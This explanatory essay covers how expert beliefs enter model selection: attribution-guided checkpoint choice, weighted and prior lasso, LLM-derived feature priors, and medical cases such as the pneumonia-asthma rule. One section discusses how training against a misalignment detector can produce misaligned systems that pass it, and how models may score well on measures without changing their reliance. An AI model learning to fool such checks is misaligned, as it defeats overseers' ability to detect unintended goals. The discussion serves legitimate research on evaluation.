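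Despite these limits, the checks should change how a team selects checkpoints. At a minimum, the team can reject an attribution method if covering the highlighted areas has no more effect than covering random ones. It can also use the effect of covering the tree as its agreement score and keep the heat maps for finding other features to test. Selecting by this score also makes agreement more likely, so the team still needs to report its search.

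Some researchers avoid separate attributions by designing networks that people can read directly. Tseng and colleagues built one in which each first-layer filter learns a single motif, partly because training penalizes two filters for responding to the same letters. In their tests, it generally missed fewer relevant motifs than methods based on attributions. A team has to choose such a design before training, so it doesn't help choose among the checkpoints of an ordinary network.

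### Why choosing is gentler than training

Training a model directly on an internal measure, such as a heat-map score, can make that measure less informative, because the model may learn to score well without changing what it relies on. Using the measure to choose among finished checkpoints optimizes for it less strongly.

The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains the difference between using a test to select AI systems and training them to pass it. Its example is a test for misaligned systems, which have goals their developers did not intend. Suppose that only 10 per cent of the available training methods produce an aligned system, and that the test passes 90 per cent of aligned systems and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. If developers try methods until one produces a system that passes, that system has a 50 per cent chance of being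 aligned, by Bayes' rule. If they train a system to pass, the post expects the chance to stay near 10 per cent, because it assumes that a small change is enough to get a misaligned system through the test and that training is good at finding such changes.

Under the figures at the start of this section, a checkpoint whose heat map highlights the tree has a 56 per cent chance of relying on the tree. If the checkpoints are like independent draws and the team keeps the first one that passes, searching does not lower this chance, because nothing in training encouraged misleading maps. Choosing one of 50 checkpoints passes at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of information from the score to the final model, whereas training on the score could adjust every parameter at every step.

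The 56 per cent applies only to the chosen checkpoint, so it does not show that good predictions depend on the tree.

The protection also weakens as the team searches harder. A team that keeps the highest score out of thousands, or uses each run's score to design the next, is more likely to find a model that scores well because of faults in the attribution method. A weak test also helps little when good models are rare. In the post's example, a model has a 1 per cent chance of being aligned, and passing a test that aligned models are twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass raises that chance to only about 2 per cent.

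A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to strictly dividing measures into those for training and those for checking, because ordinary training objectives already correlate with many of the things developers want to check. It argues that some measures are better used in training and others better kept for checking. For attribution-guided selection, a team could choose a checkpoint by its heat maps and save the covered-tree test for checking that checkpoint. If covering the tree makes no difference, the team will know that the heat maps were misleading.

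## What happens when the experts are wrong

Even if the covered-tree test confirms that a team's chosen checkpoint relies on the tree, the botanists may have been wrong to think that a good model should. If they were, the harm depends on how much weight the team gave their belief, which teams using attribution-guided selection rarely state. In some statistical methods, by contrast, experts can influence which features enter a model only through a numerical weight that the researcher has to write down, so other researchers can give the same method a false belief and measure the damage.

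### A belief as a penalty

The lasso is a way of fitting a linear model that also decides which features to leave out. It adds to the prediction error a penalty on the size of each coefficient, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The weighted lasso lets the penalty differ between features. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

½ × average squared error + λ × Σ wⱼ|βⱼ|

Here λ sets the overall strength of the penalty and wⱼ is the weight for feature j. The weights are small for features experts expect to matter and large for features they doubt.

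If the features are uncorrelated and standardised, the weighted lasso keeps a feature only when the absolute value of its estimated effect exceeds λwⱼ. Suppose each estimate has a standard error of 0.1 and λ is 0.3. With every weight at 1, the lasso keeps only features whose estimates are more than three standard errors from zero. If the team halves the penalty on expected features and doubles it on the others, the thresholds become 0.15 and 0.6.

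| Feature | True effect | Chance of being kept, equal weights | Chance of being kept, expert weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.4 | 84% | 99% |
| Expected | None | 0.3% | 13% |
| Unexpected | 0.4 | 84% | 2% |
| Unexpected | None | 0.3% | Almost 0% |

Wrong expert beliefs hurt the lasso much more than correct ones help it. Suppose only one of two features has an effect, and the experts say which one they think it is. With equal weights, the lasso gets both features right 84 per cent of the time. With the experts' weights, it does so 99 per cent of the time if they picked the right feature and 2 per cent if they picked the wrong one. The weights therefore help only if the experts are right more than 84 per cent of the time, or more than 90 per cent if λ is 0.2.

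More data fixes only one of the two errors. With four times as many cases, the standard error falls to 0.05, and a team would usually reduce λ in proportion, to 0.15. The lasso then keeps the unexpected feature with a real effect 98 per cent of the time. But because the threshold for the expected feature with no effect has shrunk along with the noise, the lasso still keeps that feature 13 per cent of the time, though with a smaller coefficient.

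### A belief as a probability

The Bayesian version uses the same rule as the earlier comparison of two checkpoints. The posterior odds that a feature matters are the experts' prior odds times the Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio that allows for uncertainty about the size of the effect. Suppose experts give a feature prior odds of 4 to 1 and the team reports posterior odds of 12 to 1. A reader can divide 12 by 4 to find that the data contributed a factor of 3. Someone who started at even odds should then end at 3 to 1, and a sceptic who started at 1 to 4 should end at 3 to 4. Readers who disagree with the experts can therefore still use the result, provided the team has stated the prior.

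Alexander and Mortveit (2026), in *A Mathematical Optimization Approach for Expert-Informed Bayesian Best Subset Selection*, show how such odds can guide the choice of features. Each feature has a probability p, set by the experts, of belonging in the model. If σ² is the variance of the noise, their method looks for the set of features that minimises

(sum of squared errors) / 2σ² − Σ ln(p/(1 − p))

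where the second sum runs over the features in the set. When features are uncorrelated, adding one whose estimate is z standard errors from zero lowers the first term by z²/2. A feature the experts doubt therefore gets in only if z²/2 exceeds the logarithm of the odds against it.

| Experts' probability that the feature matters | Standard errors from zero needed to include it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 |
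| 1% | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 3.7 |
| 0% | No estimate is enough |

If an effect is 0.4 and its standard error is 0.1, the estimate will on average be four standard errors from zero, which is usually enough to overcome expert odds of 999 to 1 against the effect. With more cases, z grows for any real effect while the experts' term stays the same, so their influence fades. But Alexander and Mortveit turn a probability of 0 or 1 into a fixed rule that excludes or includes the feature whatever the data show.

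No tests of the method have been reported yet, and its way of turning expert opinions into probabilities can produce a 0 or 1 by accident. Experts may rank the features instead of giving probabilities. Under the formula for complete rankings, a feature that every expert ranks first gets a probability of 1, and a feature that every expert ranks last gets 0. If the experts think all ten features matter but all rank the same one last, the formula in effect bans it. Combining probabilities can also overstate confidence, because the method assumes that experts form their views independently. If three experts each give a feature 90 per cent, the method calculates a 97 per cent chance that a majority favour it. That increase is too large if, for example, the three are hydrologists who learned from the same textbook.

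### Rejection as a prior of zero

A team that rejects every checkpoint that disagrees with the experts is using the last row of that table. In the earlier comparison of checkpoints A and B, the better one wins 60 per cent of the cases on which they differ, so each case by which B leads multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5. A team that starts at 3 to 1 for A should switch to B when B leads by three cases. At starting odds of 1,000 to 1 it should switch at a lead of 18, and at a million to 1, at 35. A team that never switches is behaving as if B had no chance of being the better model, because with any other starting odds a large enough lead would justify switching.

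Prior odds of zero stay zero when multiplied by any Bayes factor, so the team's conclusion doesn't reflect any of the evidence for B. Readers can't recover that evidence without the validation scores of the checkpoints the team discarded.

The weighted score that Jia and colleagues used for the kahikatea photographs is less extreme, but it also gives agreement the same weight however much evidence accumulates. With accuracy and agreement weighted equally, an advantage of 0.1 in agreement outweighs any accuracy loss of less than 10 points, which is 10 extra mistakes in 100 validation cases or 1,000 in 10,000. These losses are very different under Bayes' rule, since odds of 3 to 1 justify ignoring a lead of two cases however many cases there are. The tie-breaker argument for expert knowledge therefore supports a rule that accepts a smaller loss of accuracy as the validation set grows.

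### Tests with right and wrong beliefs

#### Lists of features

The prior lasso, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2016, starts from a list of features that earlier research found relevant. It first fits a model that has to keep everything on the list. It then replaces each observed outcome with a blend,

(observed outcome + η × prediction from the list) / (1 + η)

and fits an ordinary lasso to the blended outcomes. If the river's flow was 30 and the list-based model predicts 36, the blend is 33 when η is 1 and 35 when η is 5. Setting η to 0 ignores the list, and researchers choose η by how well the final model predicts separate validation cases.

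*Adaptive Multi-Prior Lasso for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to several lists and tested it on simulated data with 1,000 features, 20 of which mattered in the linear version. When every list was correct, all the methods built on the prior lasso beat the plain lasso. When every list was worthless, the models that relied entirely on a list did worst, because they kept irrelevant features. The new method, which gives less weight to lists that fit the data badly, did about as well as the plain lasso.

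Partly wrong lists could still help. In one example with 400 cases, Xu and colleagues used two lists of 20 features. Half the features on each list were irrelevant, but this was still much better than chance because only 2 per cent of all features mattered. The total error in the coefficients was 1.70 for the plain lasso, 0.92 with the better list and 0.87 with both.

*Learning Credible Models* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2017) used 4,739 variables to predict which hospital patients would catch *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection. Specialists had identified 264 of these variables as known risk factors. A model limited to those 264 had an AUC of 0.598, while a plain lasso using all the variables reached 0.760. A model trained with a penalty that favours the known risk factors over other variables carrying the same information reached 0.753, and the known risk factors ranked much higher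 in it. Favouring the experts' list therefore reduced predictive performance only slightly, while using nothing but the list reduced it a lot.

The researchers imitated mistaken experts by shuffling the list at random, which lowered the AUC only slightly, to 0.748. The drop was larger on a second dataset, about deaths in intensive care, where the shuffled list scored 0.792 and the plain lasso 0.823. They also ran a simulation meant to cover mistaken experts, but it was an easy test because, in each group of related features, they assigned the whole effect to the features on the experts' list. The experts could be wrong about how large an effect was, but hardly ever about which features had one.

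#### Scores from language models

Few experts have time to score a thousand features, so researchers have begun to ask large language models instead. In *LLM-Lasso* (Zhang, Sagan and colleagues, 2025), a language model gives each feature a penalty, and that penalty raised to a power becomes the feature's weight in the lasso. Cross-validation selects the power by repeatedly holding out part of the training data for checking, and a power of zero makes every weight equal.

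LLM-Lasso's cross-validation score can never be worse than the plain lasso's, because the plain lasso is one of the options it chooses from. The paper's claim that the method can never do worse holds only for that score, which is noisy, so the chosen option may do worse on new data. In one test, the researchers took 1,592 genes used to tell two lymphomas apart and replaced the names of the 800 most relevant with random strings. The language model gave made-up reasons for the scores it assigned to the genes. LLM-Lasso still did about as well as the plain lasso, whereas a method that used the language model's scores directly did worse than choosing genes at random.

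Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, found a weakness in LLM-Lasso by gradually varying the quality of the importance scores it was given. They simulated data with 1,000 features, 20 of them relevant, and scored each feature from 1 to 5. They rated the quality of the scores on a scale where 0.5 means random and 1 means perfect. At a quality of 0.7 or below, LLM-Lasso's error in the coefficients was up to 1.64 times that of the plain lasso. With 100 cases and a quality of 0.7, it kept irrelevant features with the top score 35.6 per cent of the time and never kept a relevant feature with the lowest score. These are the two errors in the weighted-lasso example. Skinner and colleagues suspect that middling scores are accurate enough for cross-validation to favour using them, and that their errors then distort the result. However, they measured error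 in the coefficients, and cross-validation is designed only to limit error in prediction.

Their own method puts the scores into the prior probability that each feature belongs in the model:

probability for feature j = s × wⱼ^η / (average of w^η over all features)

The base rate s is the expected share of features that matter, and η sets how far the scores can move a feature's probability from that rate. If η is 0, every feature gets the base rate. If η is 2, a feature with a score of 5 gets 25 times the probability of a feature with a score of 1. The method estimates η from the data, starting from a 50 per cent chance that it is 0. With random scores, its error stayed close to that of the same method without scores. With good scores (quality 0.9) and 100 cases, its error fell to about a quarter of the error without scores.

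They also predicted kidney injury after heart surgery in five groups of 163 to 265 patients, each with more than 1,000 features. In the main version of their method, scores from a language model lowered the squared prediction error by an average of 5 per cent. The error rose in all five groups when they asked the language model for the probabilities directly.

The same experiment shows how circular reasoning can return even with an explicit prior. With the language model's scores, the method selected the amount of blood transfused during surgery, which it had missed without them. Skinner and colleagues present this as more clinically sound because the medical literature already links transfusions to kidney injury. But the scores also draw on that literature, so the match with it adds little evidence. The lower prediction error is better evidence.

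Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, protect against bad feature-importance scores by averaging models that use the scores to different degrees, including some that ignore them. They weight each model by how well it predicts held-out cases. When they inverted the scores, so that irrelevant features looked important, the average performed about as well as one built without scores. With the real scores, errors fell by 26 per cent on a leukaemia dataset with 1,000 genes and 189 patients, and by less than 5 per cent on each of the other seven datasets. In simulations with perfect scores, the gains were large when features far outnumbered cases and almost disappeared with 500 cases and 30 features.

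A team choosing checkpoints could copy this approach by averaging the predictions of the most accurate checkpoint and the one that agrees most with experts, using further held-out data to set the weights. But it would no longer have a single checkpoint whose attributions it could show to experts.

All these safeguards detect a false belief by the worse predictions it leads to. They cannot help with near-duplicates such as the river's two gauges, because lowering the penalty on gauge A barely reduces validation accuracy, even if gauge B is the better guide. Experts also tend to err by choosing features closely related to the right ones, and these mistakes are harder to detect than random or inverted lists.

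### Penalties on a network's attributions

A neural network has no single coefficient for each feature, so researchers penalise its attributions instead. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) asked people to mark the inputs that should not matter in each example. During training, they penalised the squared gradient of the model's output with respect to those inputs.

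In a linear model, the gradient for a feature is its coefficient, so penalizing the squared gradients of the marked features means penalizing their squared coefficients. A squared penalty shrinks a coefficient but does not set it to zero. If experts wrongly mark a useful feature, the model therefore relies on it less but still uses it, and someone who inspects the model can still find it. For example, if the team adds 2β² to half the average squared error, an uncorrelated feature with an estimated effect of 0.4 keeps a coefficient of 0.08.

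Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, extend the idea to other penalties on the attributions, with λ again setting their strength. They interpret such a penalty as the logarithm of a prior probability over attributions, so the penalty is larger for explanations that experts find unlikely. It can also express beliefs about how attributions relate, such as that neighbouring pixels should matter about equally. The researchers warn that the gradient for an important input can be zero if the network's response to it has levelled off. A network can therefore satisfy a gradient penalty while relying on an input that experts think it should ignore.

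Erion and colleagues tested the belief about neighbouring pixels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Training with it lowered accuracy on ordinary test photographs from 93 to 85 per cent. When they added heavy visual noise to the photographs, the same network was more than twice as accurate as one trained normally. Whether the belief helped depended on the photographs, so the team had to know which kind the network would be used on. They had allowed a loss of up to 10 per cent in accuracy when they set λ. With a limit of 1 per cent, the network still resisted noise better than the normally trained one, but by less.

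Researchers can also have a network learn how important to expect each feature to be. Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, trained a second, small network to predict each gene's importance from known facts about it, such as whether it regulates other genes. They penalised the main network when its attributions differed from these predictions. On data about Alzheimer's disease, the squared error was 0.78 for an ordinary network, 0.67 with the facts about genes and 0.82 with random numbers in place of the facts. On data about how leukaemia responds to a drug, the errors were 0.94, 0.79 and 0.92. The differences are not much larger than the uncertainty in the figures, and random numbers are uninformative rather than misleading, so these tests don't show how a confident but false belief would affect the main network.

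A strong penalty based on a false belief can push a network to parameters that ordinary training would never reach. Choosing among checkpoints cannot do this. An advantage of the penalty is that the team can publish its weight, λ, and anyone with the data can retrain the network with λ set to zero.

### Three disagreements in medicine

In simulations the right answer is known from the start, but in three medical cases researchers had to work out whether the experts or the model had missed something. These cases are famous because the disagreements were striking, so they can't be used to estimate how often experts are right.

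#### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Caruana and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one program learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the rule and sent these patients home would have withheld the care that lowered their risk.

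A neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression, because nobody could see what else the network had learned. Caruana and colleagues later analysed the same data with a model that doctors can read and edit. This model learned the asthma effect again, along with similar effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain.

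Attribution-guided selection could have caught the problem, but only if its score recorded whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction. Doctors would list asthma as an important feature, so a score that measured only how strongly a checkpoint relied on the expected features would have favored using asthma, even though the network used it in the wrong direction. Every checkpoint had also learned from the same misleading records, so there might have been no safe one to choose. With the model that Caruana and colleagues used, doctors can simply delete the asthma term.

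This case also shows when experts are right to give an alternative no weight. More records from the same hospitals would have kept showing that patients with asthma rarely died. But the hospitals needed to know what would happen to these patients without intensive care, and the records included few who had gone without it. The doctors therefore did not need to change their belief because of the records.

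#### Knee pain

Radiologists grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from 1957 and relies on signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients, and these grades explain little of the difference. Many doctors therefore looked for causes outside the knee, such as stress.

In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict patients' own reports of pain from their X-rays. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9 per cent of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43 per cent. The X-rays evidently contained information about pain that the standard grades left out.

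The effect of attribution-guided selection here would have depended on what the experts marked. If they had outlined the bone spurs and the narrowed joint space, the method would have favoured the checkpoints closest to the existing scale and lost some of the new information. Average accuracy might have fallen only a little, with most of the loss among patients whose pain the scale already missed. If the experts had outlined the whole knee, the method could have kept the useful signal while rejecting checkpoints that relied on the labels on the film.

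The training target mattered too. If the researchers had trained the network to reproduce radiologists' grades, its accuracy would have measured agreement with the radiologists, and a network that detected more than they did would have appeared less accurate. Using patients' reports of pain instead let the researchers judge both the network and the radiologists.

#### Tissue around breast tumours

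Pathologists grade breast cancer by how far the cancer cells form tubes, how abnormal their nuclei look and how often they divide. In *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*, Beck, Sangoi and colleagues (2011) used a computer to measure 6,642 features in microscope images, including features of the stroma, the connective tissue around the cancer cells. The survival model they built with data from 248 Dutch patients also predicted survival among 328 patients in Vancouver. Three features of the stroma were more strongly linked to survival than the model's features of the cancer cells.

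The researchers selected features with a form of lasso, so the earlier example applies almost directly. Doubling the penalty on everything outside the standard grading system could easily have eliminated the stromal features, since 248 patients give only rough estimates. A team that chose image networks by how well their heat maps matched outlines of the cancer cells would have made the same mistake.

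#### Telling the cases apart

In each case, a model used a signal in a way that standard medical knowledge did not predict. The doctors in the pneumonia project could explain how the pattern had arisen and why it would fail if hospitals acted on it. Nobody had a comparable reason to distrust the stroma or the unscored parts of the knee, which the grading systems left out. Before rejecting a checkpoint for using a feature, a team should therefore ask experts why they distrust that feature. If their only reason is that the feature is not on their list, the team should just give it a low prior probability, which good data can overturn.

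Testing at another hospital may not settle whether the experts are wrong. The stromal features passed such a test, but the asthma rule would probably have passed one too, because other hospitals also treat patients with asthma aggressively. A better test uses cases where the experts' reason would make a difference, such as patients with asthma who did not receive intensive care.

Such tests are possible only when someone has noticed a disagreement. A team that automatically discards checkpoints for disagreeing with experts would have kept the doctors' view in all three cases without ever learning that there was anything to explain. With little extra work, the team can avoid this by saving the most accurate checkpoint that disagrees, showing the experts what it relies on, and asking them to explain it.
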